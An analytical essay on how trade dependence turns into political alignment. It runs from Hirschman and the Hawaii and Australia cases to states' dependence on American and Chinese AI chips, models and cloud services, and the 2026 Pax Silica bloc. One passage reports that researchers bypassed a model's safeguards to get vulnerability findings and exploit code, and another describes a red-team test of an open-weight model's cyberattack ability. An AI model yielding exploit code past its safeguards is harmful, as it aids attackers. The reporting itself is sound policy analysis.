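Hirschman distinguished two ways that trade strengthens a state. Through the supply effect, imports give the state more of what it needs for war, such as oil or metals. Through the influence effect, its partners come to depend on the trade so much that they will make concessions to keep it. A government that can stop the trade has this influence even if it never makes a threat.

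A country's influence over a trading partner depends on how much the partner gains from the trade, how long and difficult it would be to adjust to losing it, and how powerful the people are whose income depends on it. Terms that favor the partner can therefore create more dependence than bad ones. A government seeking influence should trade with small, poor countries that rely on a few products, and pay high prices for goods they would struggle to sell elsewhere.

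After 1934, Germany ran its trade with south-eastern Europe through clearing accounts, which avoided the need for gold or foreign currency. A German importer of Bulgarian tobacco paid marks into an account in Berlin, and Bulgaria's central bank paid the exporter in Bulgarian money. Bulgaria could spend the marks only on German goods. The more it sold, the larger its claim on Germany became, and the more it stood to lose from a quarrel. Germany also often paid above world prices, which gave farmers little reason to look for other buyers.

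Both sides could profit from such an arrangement. The economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Geoeconomics and Rethinking the Logic of Trade* (2026), credit Hirschman with rejecting the view that trade is geopolitically harmless because it is voluntary and benefits everyone involved.

Later research has questioned how much of this dependence Germany created. Ritschl (2001), in *Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small*, used archival records of Germany's foreign exchange balances from 1938 to 1940 and found that trade policy alone had only a small effect. South-eastern Europe had come to depend on Germany partly because its trade with the Soviet Union had collapsed. In his adjusted figures, the regional pattern of trade resembled that of 1913. Exploitation generally began with military occupation, and was then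 massive.

Ritschl's findings count more against the idea that Germany plundered its neighbours through trade than against Hirschman's account of influence, which applies best when the trading partner benefits from the relationship. They do weaken the claim that a clever trade policy can quickly create dependence where geography and history have not already favoured it. They also make it harder to say what trade contributed to the alliances of 1940 and 1941, since Germany could enforce its demands with its armies.

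### Threats and changed interests

Dependence can influence a government in two different ways. One is coercion, in which the leader threatens to cut off something valuable and the government complies because refusing would hurt it more. Its preferences stay the same, so it has good reason to look for another supplier and to stop complying once it finds one.

Economic dependence can also gradually change what the weaker country wants. Companies that trade with the leader grow, hire workers and gain political influence, while those that compete with it shrink. Hirschman expected exporters to lobby for friendly relations with the power that bought their goods, and called them a "commercial fifth column". In *Strategy, Economic Relations, and the Definition of National Interests*, Rawi Abdelal and Jonathan Kirshner argue that scholars have concentrated on coercion and neglected this mechanism,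 which needs no threat. A government that follows the leader for this reason may sincerely believe it is pursuing the national interest, and it may be right, given the economy the country now has.

Hawaii is one example. In 1875 the Hawaiian kingdom signed a treaty that let its sugar into the United States duty-free. Planters expanded quickly and sold almost everything to American buyers. When the two governments renewed the treaty in 1887, the United States obtained exclusive use of Pearl Harbor as a naval station. In 1890 Congress abolished the duty on all imported sugar and paid a bounty to growers in the United States, which wiped out Hawaii's advantage. In 1893 a group led by planters and businessmen, many of American descent, overthrew Queen Liliʻuokalani and asked the United States to annex the islands, which it did in 1898.

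Hawaii's case shows how far trade can change a country's politics, but Hawaiians as a whole did not come to support annexation. More than 21,000 people, mostly Native Hawaiians, signed petitions against it in 1897. Trade had enriched a minority with close ties to the United States, and American marines landed during the coup. A country may respond very differently to economic dependence if its exporters cannot seize power and its leading customer has no troops nearby.

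The two mechanisms also work at different speeds. Coercion can work in weeks, but it makes the target and other states wary. Changing a country's interests may take decades, and it gives people there a stake in continuing the relationship. A leader that rises within a few years has many chances to threaten other countries but little time to reshape their politics, unless its products spread through their economies just as fast.

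### Control of the hubs

Hirschman mostly considered trade between pairs of countries. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) looks instead at the networks through which modern economies exchange money and information. These networks tend to have a few hubs that almost everyone uses, because a payment system or a data service is more useful when others have already joined it. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", and can shut others out, which they call the "chokepoint effect".

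SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist finance. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European Union sanctions, with strong American encouragement. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran. France, Germany and Britain stayed in, but SWIFT again suspended some Iranian banks. In January 2019 the three governments set up their own channel for trade with Iran. It completed its first transaction, for medical goods, only in March 2020, and closed in 2023.

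European governments had large economies, capable banks and a clear wish to resist, but they could not build a useful alternative in time. They still did not adopt American policy on Iran. They kept supporting the nuclear agreement, so the economic coercion largely failed with governments even though it worked on companies.

Farrell and Newman argue that a state can use a network hub it controls against other countries only if it has domestic laws and agencies that let it give orders to the companies running the hub. Once a government has used a hub this way, the targets may start building around it, which would make it harder to use again.

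### Preparing for coercion

Governments can anticipate some of this, and in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model how they might respond. In the model, every government first sets taxes and subsidies for its own companies, and can encourage them to use a domestic alternative to the leader's product. The leader then makes foreign companies choose between meeting its demands and losing access. Finally, the companies decide and production takes place.

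A company will comply if

*V* − *T* ≥ *V*ₒ

where *V* is what it earns with access to the leader's product, *T* is the cost of the leader's demands, and *V*ₒ is what it would earn without access. The leader's power is the gap between *V* and *V*ₒ. It can widen this gap by making its own product better or by making the alternatives worse, so it encourages foreign companies to rely on it more than would be efficient. The weaker government does the opposite and tries to raise *V*ₒ.

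An example with invented numbers shows why a government might refuse a product that everyone agrees is better. Suppose a country would earn 100 using the leader's payment system and 80 using only its own. If it relies on the leader's system and then loses access, it earns 60, because its own system has deteriorated. A leader that extracts as much as it can will therefore demand 40, leaving the country with 60. A government that expects this is better off keeping the leader's system out and earning 80.

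In the simplest version of the model, every country reasons this way and cuts itself off. The leader loses all its power, and everyone is worse off than if nobody could coerce anyone. Clayton and colleagues describe this as an extreme result. In the general version, governments move away from what the leader controls but don't necessarily abandon it, and they mainly protect industries where large scale makes a big difference. If a country cannot improve its fallback position by acting early, its best policy is to do nothing.

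The leader can prevent some of this by limiting itself. If it could bind itself to take no more than 10 in the example, the country would join and keep 90, and the leader would get 10 instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues interpret international institutions partly as commitments of this kind. Rules that constrain only the leader can still be in its interest, because they make other countries more willing to stay dependent.

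They also show that power rises steeply as the leader approaches complete control of a product. If the leader supplies a share *ω* of a country's foreign purchases and withdraws it, the price of the foreign supply as a whole rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − *ω*))^(1/(*σ* − 1))

where *σ* measures how easily buyers can replace one foreign supplier's version with another's. Clayton and colleagues use 1.78 for financial services, which are hard to replace, and 6 for the other goods and services they group together. Putting their values into the formula gives these increases:

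| Leader's share of foreign supply | Financial services | Other goods and services |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 80 per cent | 7.9 times | 1.4 times |
| 90 per cent | 19 times | 1.6 times |

The loss to the whole economy is much smaller, because foreign finance is a small part of total spending and companies can turn to domestic suppliers. The estimates of *σ* for finance are also noisy, and when *σ* is near 1 a small error changes the result a lot. Even so, reducing the leader's share from 90 to 80 per cent more than halves the price increase in finance, so a modest second supplier provides considerable protection. A small economy can get this protection from a rival power's firms without becoming equally dependent on the rival.

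The model predicts hedging. A state that wants to keep the benefits of the leader's products without accepting its orders should buy mostly from the leader and maintain an alternative. The model also implies a limit on the leader's demands, because a state will refuse any demand that would hurt it more than being cut off. A state may agree to vote with the leader at the United Nations, but it probably would not give up an alliance that protects it from invasion.

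The companies may comply even when their government wants them to refuse, because each considers its own losses and ignores the effect on the country. The French oil company Total, for example, left a large Iranian gas project in 2018 to avoid American sanctions, although France wanted European companies to stay. In a separate paper on the targets of coercion, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger explain that this narrow focus gives the leader a reason to threaten private companies directly, because it has to outweigh only the company's own losses and may gain something worth much more. The leader gives up part of that advantage when it presses governments instead, but a government can influence companies that the leader could not easily reach.

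The model has only one leader able to make threats. With two, a weaker state could play them off against each other, or could face incompatible demands from both. The model also leaves out military power. In an overview of the field, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger acknowledge that they set aside "important and connected military issues". That is reasonable for an economist studying sanctions, but a government choosing an ally has to take those issues into account.

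### Asia's response to China

China is the best modern test of whether dependence produces followers. It has grown fast and become the largest trading partner of most of its neighbours, several of which have territorial disputes with it.

David Kang, in *Getting Asia Wrong* (2003), argued that theories based on Europe had led scholars to expect a balancing coalition against China that Asian states were not forming. Some even seemed to be bandwagoning with it. He thought they saw China's growth as an opportunity, and that their history had accustomed them to a strong China at the centre of a stable order. In later work he pointed out that East Asian military spending had roughly halved as a share of the economy between the late 1980s and 2015. But these economies were growing so quickly that a government could spend a smaller share each year and still buy more weapons.

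Amitav Acharya replied in *Will Asia's Past Be Its Future?* that Kang had mistaken economic self-interest for political alignment. Governments would trade with China whether or not they wanted to follow it, so Acharya did not count trade as bandwagoning without military alignment, and he saw little of that. He also doubted that an order from the tributary era could return among modern states that value their sovereignty and have built regional institutions such as ASEAN.

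On the definition used here, Acharya has the better case. Kang is right that most of these governments have avoided openly opposing China, but that is closer to accommodation or hedging than to active support. In September 2023, for example, Vietnam raised its relations with the United States to the highest level it offers any country, and that December it agreed to build a "community with a shared future" with China. Vietnam has fought China, disputes islands with it, and depends heavily on Chinese components for its exports.

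Economic exposure also predicts alignment poorly across the region. If dependence alone produced followers, the countries most exposed to China should be among them. Clayton and colleagues estimate that almost all of China's economic power in 2019 came from manufacturing. Of the fourteen countries they chart, those most exposed to a Chinese cut-off are Singapore, Vietnam, the Philippines, Thailand and South Korea. Yet the Philippines, Thailand and South Korea are American treaty allies, and Singapore hosts American ships and aircraft.

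The political scientist Robert Ross found that economic dependence on China did not lead states to align with it unless they were also vulnerable to its military power. In a 2006 article he contrasted South Korea and Taiwan, which lay within reach of China's forces and were moving towards accommodation, with maritime states such as Japan and Singapore, which the American navy still protected. These maritime states strengthened their defence ties with Washington even as their trade with China grew.

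Since then, the maritime states have mostly behaved as he expected, but South Korea and Taiwan have not kept moving towards China. In 2016 South Korea agreed to host THAAD, an American missile defence system. China said the system's radar could look into its territory. It stopped group tours to South Korea, and the Korean company Lotte, which had provided the land, had to close most of its supermarkets in China. In October 2017 South Korea's foreign minister said that her country was not considering further deployments, but the system stayed. Dependence and vulnerability may therefore both be necessary for alignment but not enough to produce it, particularly when American troops are already in the country.

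The dispute over the South China Sea shows why fear can outweigh profit. According to *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*, South-East Asian states would have little reason to give up closer economic ties to balance against China if China could irrevocably renounce its claims there. But, as in Powell's argument about rising powers, China cannot easily make such a promise believable. A neighbour that trades more with China would gain more from the promise, but trade does not make the promise believable.

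### What the statistics show

Statistical studies usually measure alignment by votes in the UN General Assembly. Gustavo Flores-Macías and Sarah Kreps (2013) studied China's trade with Africa and Latin America between 1992 and 2006 and found that countries that traded more with China tended to agree with it more on foreign policy. Among studies of China's rise, this is probably the strongest statistical support for Hirschman's argument.

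Scott Kastner's *Buying Influence?* (2016) finds a more mixed pattern across issues. Countries that depended more on trade with China were more willing to recognise it as a market economy, a status that makes it harder to impose anti-dumping duties on Chinese exports. The relationship was less clear for positions on Taiwan and Tibet. A government may give way more easily on a technical trade question, where its own exporters want it to and few voters care.

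The economic damage from defying China also seems to be limited. Andreas Fuchs and Nils-Hendrik Klann estimated that when a country's leaders met the Dalai Lama, the Tibetan spiritual leader whom China regards as a separatist, its exports to China fell by 8 to 17 per cent, depending on the method, and recovered within about two years. For a country that sends 10 per cent of its exports to China, a fall of that size would reduce total exports by 0.8 to 1.7 per cent. Many governments have still decided that a meeting isn't worth it. Norway's leaders declined to meet the Dalai Lama in 2014, when China had frozen relations over the award of the Nobel Peace Prize to the dissident Liu Xiaobo. In 2016 Norway promised not to support actions that undermined China's core interests, and relations resumed, but Norway remained a member of NATO throughout.

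None of these studies can easily separate the effect of trade on politics from the effect of politics on trade. Clayton and colleagues cite research that found countries bought more American goods after the CIA intervened in them during the Cold War, so there the political influence came first. Money can also reward agreement that already exists. Researchers working with AidData, a project that tracks development finance, estimated that African countries would receive 86 per cent more official aid on average if they voted with China an extra 10 per cent of the time. That estimate is compatible with China simply giving more to its friends.

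UN votes have two further weaknesses as a measure. Developing countries often agreed with China on human rights and sovereignty before they traded much with it. Voting also commits a state to little, since it can move several points closer to China in the voting record without granting a base, joining a sanctions campaign or dropping an ally.

### Australia from 2020

China was buying well over a third of Australia's goods exports when, in April 2020, the Australian government called for an independent inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. Relations were already poor, partly because Australia had barred the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network in 2018. In May China imposed duties of 80.5 per cent on Australian barley and suspended imports from four abattoirs. Over the following months it restricted coal, timber, lobsters and other goods. In November the Chinese embassy gave Australian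 journalists a list of fourteen grievances, which included the Huawei decision and funding for research critical of China. In March 2021 China set duties of between 116 and 218 per cent on Australian wine.

Many Australian producers found other buyers. In September 2021 the treasurer, Josh Frydenberg, said that exports of the targeted goods to China had fallen by about A$5.4 billion over a year, while exports of the same goods to the rest of the world had risen by A$4.4 billion. Some of the new sales were due to good harvests and high prices and might have happened anyway. Australian coal went to India, Japan and South Korea, and barley to Saudi Arabia. Winemakers did much worse, because they had developed expensive wines for Chinese customers and could not sell as much of them elsewhere.

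China also depended on Australia. It bought about 60 per cent of its imported iron ore there and had no comparable alternative supplier, so it did not restrict that trade. The price of iron ore reached a record in May 2021, and Australia's total export earnings from China rose during the dispute. On Hirschman's reasoning, China had a strong position in wine but a weak one in iron ore, the most valuable trade.

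Some Australians did argue for better relations with China, as the interest mechanism predicts. Mark McGowan, the premier of Western Australia, where the iron ore comes from, repeatedly criticised the federal government for antagonising its biggest customer. But public opinion moved the other way. In the Lowy Institute's annual poll, the share of Australians who saw China as more of a security threat than an economic partner rose from 41 per cent in 2020 to 63 per cent in 2021.

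In September 2021, during the period of greatest Chinese economic pressure, Australia moved closer to China's main rival by announcing AUKUS, an agreement with the United States and Britain to obtain nuclear-powered submarines. China's trade restrictions didn't prevent this move, but they probably weren't its main cause either, since China's military build-up had worried Australian planners for years.

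Australia was especially well placed to resist China. It is far away, has been an American ally since 1951 and sells commodities that other countries also want. A small manufacturing country that borders China, has no protector and depends on one specialised product would have far fewer options. Australia was also losing a customer, whereas a country that loses its only supplier of an essential input may have to shut factories until it finds another.

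The Labor government elected in May 2022 softened its language and suspended Australia's complaints at the World Trade Organization while China reviewed the duties. China removed the duties on barley in August 2023 and on wine in March 2024. Australia kept the submarine agreement and the ban on Huawei.

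## How far do other states depend on an AI leader's models, chips and cloud services?

A state cut off by an AI leader would need a new supplier, whereas China's trade restrictions left Australian producers looking for new customers. Some parts of the AI supply chain have only one or two suppliers. A modern AI service needs specialised chips, data centres to house them, a model that developers train and run there, and the applications that firms and governments build on that model. Other states depend on the United States at every layer, and on China at some. Their exposure depends on who else sells the same thing and how quickly the supply could stop.

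### Where the computing power is

*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of national AI projects launched by the Washington think tank CNAS in April 2026, reports that the United States and China are home to 90 per cent of the computing power required for building and running frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time.

The estimate rests on data published in June 2025 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. Epoch measured the performance of clusters of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, so the figure shows where the large clusters are but not who owns them or who can rent time on them. Fortune (2026) repeated it as a share of "global computing power", a much broader claim. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat Epoch's Chinese cluster figures as a lower bound because they include only verified systems.

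Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, using customs records to trace where AI chips go. Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves 18 per cent for everyone else, compared with 10 per cent in the earlier estimate.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Some of the computing power located outside the United States therefore belongs to American companies.

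### Chips and data centres

The American company Nvidia designs the chips that most AI developers use. CNAS found Nvidia chips in 45 per cent of the national infrastructure projects it tracks.

A middle power that lost access to Nvidia's chips could not expect Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, to fill the gap soon. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that share could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028. China itself needs more chips than it can make or legally buy. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total computing power.

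Many governments are building their own data centres. CNAS (2026) counted 16 governments backing national AI projects in 2023, and 67 countries plus the European Union by mid-2026. More than three fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and about half disclose an American one. Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion "sovereign" AI cloud, for example, runs on Oracle's cloud platform and more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. A government that builds its own data centre no longer needs to rent an American one, but it usually still needs American chips.

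Japan's Noetra project depends on American chips. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), it has investment from 44 companies and organisations and is developing models for robots and factories. Japan's manufacturers can supply operational data that few others have. But Noetra's planned cluster will use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, so Washington could still restrict its supply. In South Korea, a consortium led by SK Telecom trained its A.X K1 model from scratch, but it also relied on Nvidia, using as many as 1,536 of its chips.

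States that don't build data centres mostly rent computing power through the cloud. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together sold more than 60 per cent of the world's cloud infrastructure services in 2025.

### Models and applications

Companies in the United States and China have developed virtually all of the top-ranked AI models. Using Epoch's broader list of "notable" models, South Korea's science ministry counted 59 in 2025 from the United States, 35 from China and eight from South Korea. The American lead is larger in revenue. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as America's OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

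There is no comparable count for applications, but many of them depend on the foreign models they are built on. The Indian company Tata Consultancy Services, for example, plans to give Anthropic's Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries and to build products on it for banks, hospitals and public agencies. These customers would be buying from an Indian company, but their service could still stop if Anthropic, which is American, withdrew the model.

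### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. The US government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, getting it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

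On 12 June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either of two models to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the directive as an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals, and it had that effect until Commerce granted a licence or an exemption.

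The order took effect immediately. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. Woodward and Rogoyski point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that customers who used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same moment, because the legal duty fell on the model's supplier.

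Graylin and Rosenwasser call the directive the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than the chips that train it. Its legal basis was contested. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had advised that using cloud software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

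The reason for the order was disputed too. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and argued that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It later reported that every model it tested, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration, though it had an obvious interest in that result. Mayer Brown thought the government's worry about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, given the models' reported offensive abilities, but found no precedent for using that worry to justify a worldwide licence requirement. The news site Tech Policy Press noted that the letter was not public, and that a report of a China-linked group gaining access to Mythos came from a single source.

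On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure regained access to the model. The department ended the requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often. The company promised to give the government more access to important new models before their release.

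Other governments reacted before they knew how long the cut-off would last. At the G7 summit in Evian, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, urged the United States to share its most advanced AI. Newsday (2026) reported his warning that American AI firms could lose value if access could be switched off like a light. He also discussed access through "trusted partners" with the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Fortune (2026) reported that many politicians looked to the French developer Mistral, which was in talks to raise $3.5 billion. But Euronews (2026) reported that European governments still disagreed about how much to spend on reducing their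 dependence.

American companies also had to adjust. OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

The episode shows that the US government can, without warning, cut off a model its allies use. It was not coercion, because Washington did not publicly demand anything from its allies in return for access. The cut-off also hurt American customers, which probably made a quick settlement more attractive. If AI companies learn to verify nationality reliably, a future order could affect only foreigners and might last longer.

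### How quickly each layer could stop

| Layer | What stops, and when | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model and applications built on it | All use, within hours | Other suppliers' models |
| Cloud services | Computing and access to data, once the provider closes the account | Copies of data stored elsewhere |
| Chips | New deliveries at once; repairs and software support later | Chips already installed, usually for several years |
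| Chipmaking equipment | New machines at once; servicing and spare parts later | Installed machines, until they need parts |
| Open-weight model | New versions | Copies already downloaded |

A provider can cut off cloud services almost as quickly as access to a hosted model. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them. Customers of an American provider may therefore have to worry about sanctions from other governments as well as from the United States.

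Delivered chips lose their value more slowly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the world's total stock of computing power grows at the same pace, a country that receives no new chips will have 40 per cent of its original share after one year, 16 per cent after two and about 6 per cent after three. Its existing applications could run as before, but it would mainly lose the ability to train competitive models and to serve many more users.

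A government can prepare for a slow decline in supply by stockpiling chips or finding another supplier. If a hosted model disappears, the government has no time to do either, so it needs a replacement ready in advance.

### What the leader needs from others

The United States cannot produce advanced AI chips alone. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's leading chips mostly in Taiwan, earned about 70 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need. Japanese companies dominate photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in chipmaking.

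Governments have used control over chipmaking supplies to pressure other states before. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened licensing for exports of photoresists and two other chipmaking materials to South Korea. South Korean firms looked for other sources and invested in domestic production, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

This leverage would be difficult to use against an AI leader because it mostly works slowly. If the Netherlands stopped exporting lithography machines, existing factories would still make chips. If South Korea stopped supplying memory or Taiwan stopped fabricating chips, new production would suffer much sooner, but the chips already in American data centres would keep running. The suppliers would also lose some of their best customers. Washington also has legal leverage, because its export rules cover some chipmaking equipment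 made abroad with American technology. ASML, for example, makes a key part of its light source in San Diego.

Brookings argues that Europe, Japan and South Korea should not use their positions to apply pressure, because this would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid. It sees mutual dependence as a reason for all sides to show restraint. That seems right for a dispute over one model or one shipment. A prolonged cut-off would be different, because the leader would need new chips to stay ahead.

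American AI companies also need foreign customers. Woodward and Rogoyski think the companies' growing foreign revenue makes withdrawal commercially unattractive, but the June directive shows that the government can override commercial interests.

Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. It also notes that Chinese companies can generally rent computing power outside China under current American rules, but those rules could change.

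### Open-weight models as a fallback

An open-weight model's trained parameters are published, so users can run it on their own machines. No government can switch off a copy that someone has already downloaded. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. That delay may hardly matter for translating documents or answering routine questions.

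The gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones can matter in cybersecurity. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance from them. But a defender who has only Kimi K3 could still face an attacker with a stronger model.

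The state also needs enough hardware to run the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so a single copy takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. That would fill the memory of about twenty Nvidia H200 chips, the type used to train South Korea's A.X K1. Serving a whole government would take many more chips. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state could run open-weight or licensed models for its government and critical infrastructure for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Many middle powers could afford that, though most would still have to buy the chips from American companies.

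Governments already use open-weight models to build national ones. Of the 25 national model projects that disclose which model they started from, 14 use Meta's Llama. Models from Mistral, Google and China's Alibaba are the next most common. If the United States banned exports of Llama, the projects would still have their copies but might not get its successors.

Governments could also restrict which open-weight models people may use. In July 2026, after reports that Washington was considering limits on Chinese models of this kind, 179 founders and companies asked it through a letter to preserve American developers' access. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a separate defence of open models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to keep their own copies of the models they rely on and the machines to run them.

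### Dependence on Chinese suppliers

Few states depend on China for AI chips, because Huawei makes too few to export many. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China's influence is greater in models. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, claims that China has the larger share of the global AI market. Revenue figures indicate the opposite, but they leave out people who download Chinese models for free, so neither CEPA's claim nor the revenue figures show how widely Chinese models are used.

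Users of a Chinese model hosted online could lose access as quickly as Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5. Those who have downloaded a Chinese model would keep it but might not get the next version. Compliance Week argues that Beijing could restrict foreign access to Chinese models with a few additions to rules it published in 2023. States that adopt these models in case Washington cuts off American ones therefore depend on Beijing to keep allowing their release.

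Robots are another possible source of dependence as AI moves into factories. China installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to figures cited by Brookings. That share doesn't measure how much other countries depend on Chinese robots, but Chinese manufacturers have a large home market in which to improve their products.

China's strongest position is in the materials that go into hardware. It refines most of the world's rare earths and makes most of the magnets that contain them, which robots and many other machines need. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements and related magnets. By early June, shortages had stopped production at some car factories and parts suppliers abroad. The shortages took weeks to develop, but other countries can't quickly replace Chinese supply because a new mine or refinery takes years to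 build.

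## Which states have joined an AI leader's bloc, and which have hedged or resisted?

The United States began organising a group of countries around the AI supply chain in late 2025, partly because of China's hold on rare earths. The group, Pax Silica, had about 25 signatories by October 2026. In July 2026, China founded its own organisation with 28 other states, and only Kazakhstan is known to belong to both. Joining either requires little of a government, so what governments buy, ban and give up is better evidence of their alignment than membership.

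### What Pax Silica asks of its members

The United States, Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 12 December 2025, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). Qatar and the United Arab Emirates followed in January. The largest group, which included the EU, Germany, Greece and Kazakhstan, joined around a summit in Washington in June 2026. Brookings counted 24 signatories in September, and RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* counted 25 in October, after Italy joined.

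The declaration is not binding. Members gain access to shared investments in AI projects, and Washington hopes to draw them into joint projects and export controls, according to Reuters' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*. Critics call the group unfocused and too centred on the United States, and Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* notes that they also question why Canada and Mexico are absent.

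At the June summit, 35 signatories endorsed a looser text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, usually called the AI Opportunity Statement. It mostly expresses wishes, and a government could sign it without changing its laws or suppliers. The signatories also promised to favour regulation that helps innovation and to mobilise private companies, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, said governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" and not mainly through restriction.

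Pax Silica's signatories promise to consult and cooperate, which is step four, accommodation, on the five-step scale from opposition to support. Many of them were already at step five for other reasons. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists 19 countries besides the United States, and at least eleven of them were already American treaty allies in NATO or the Pacific. The allies' signatures are poor evidence of bandwagoning with an American lead in AI, because these countries had allied with the United States before Pax Silica existed, most of them decades earlier. States such as India, Qatar, the Emirates and Kazakhstan are more informative.

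Pax Silica has since become a little more concrete. On 15 November 2026 its first ten signatories adopted the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints in full. The declaration defines the sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure that members should protect, and the ten governments plan working groups on subjects such as supply chains and security. It sets no penalties or financial contributions and does not forbid members to join other organisations. It uses Washington's preferred term, "super intelligence", which according to a footnote means "artificial intelligence" for some participants. The EU and Kazakhstan did not sign, but the meeting was for the founders, so this does not indicate refusal.

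### Why allies signed

On 23 June, the EU signed a declaration on joining Pax Silica, an American initiative. A week later, Washington lifted the directive that had kept EU citizens from using two American models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. France had at first opposed EU participation, but according to XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*, a Polish report, the member states had given their preliminary consent in early June.

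The early consent suggests that governments agreed because the decision was nearly complete and the declaration demanded too little to justify reopening it, though some may have hoped that membership would protect them from the next cut-off. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) gives secure supply chains and new opportunities for European business as the reasons for signing.

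Italy's decision also suggests that relations between leaders mattered less than interests. Its prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, was in a public row with President Trump when an Italian official announced on 26 June that the country would join (Reuters, *Italy to join US-led Pax Silica AI initiative despite Trump row*, 2026). Italy joined on 31 July.

Japan probably joined Pax Silica more out of fear of China than because of the U.S. lead in AI. China held up rare-earth shipments to Japan during a dispute over islands in 2010, and Japan has tried to diversify its suppliers ever since. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs attributes the country's participation to the importance it places on economic security (*Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"*, 2026). A group that promises minerals from friendlier countries would appeal to Japan even if the United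 States had no lead in AI.

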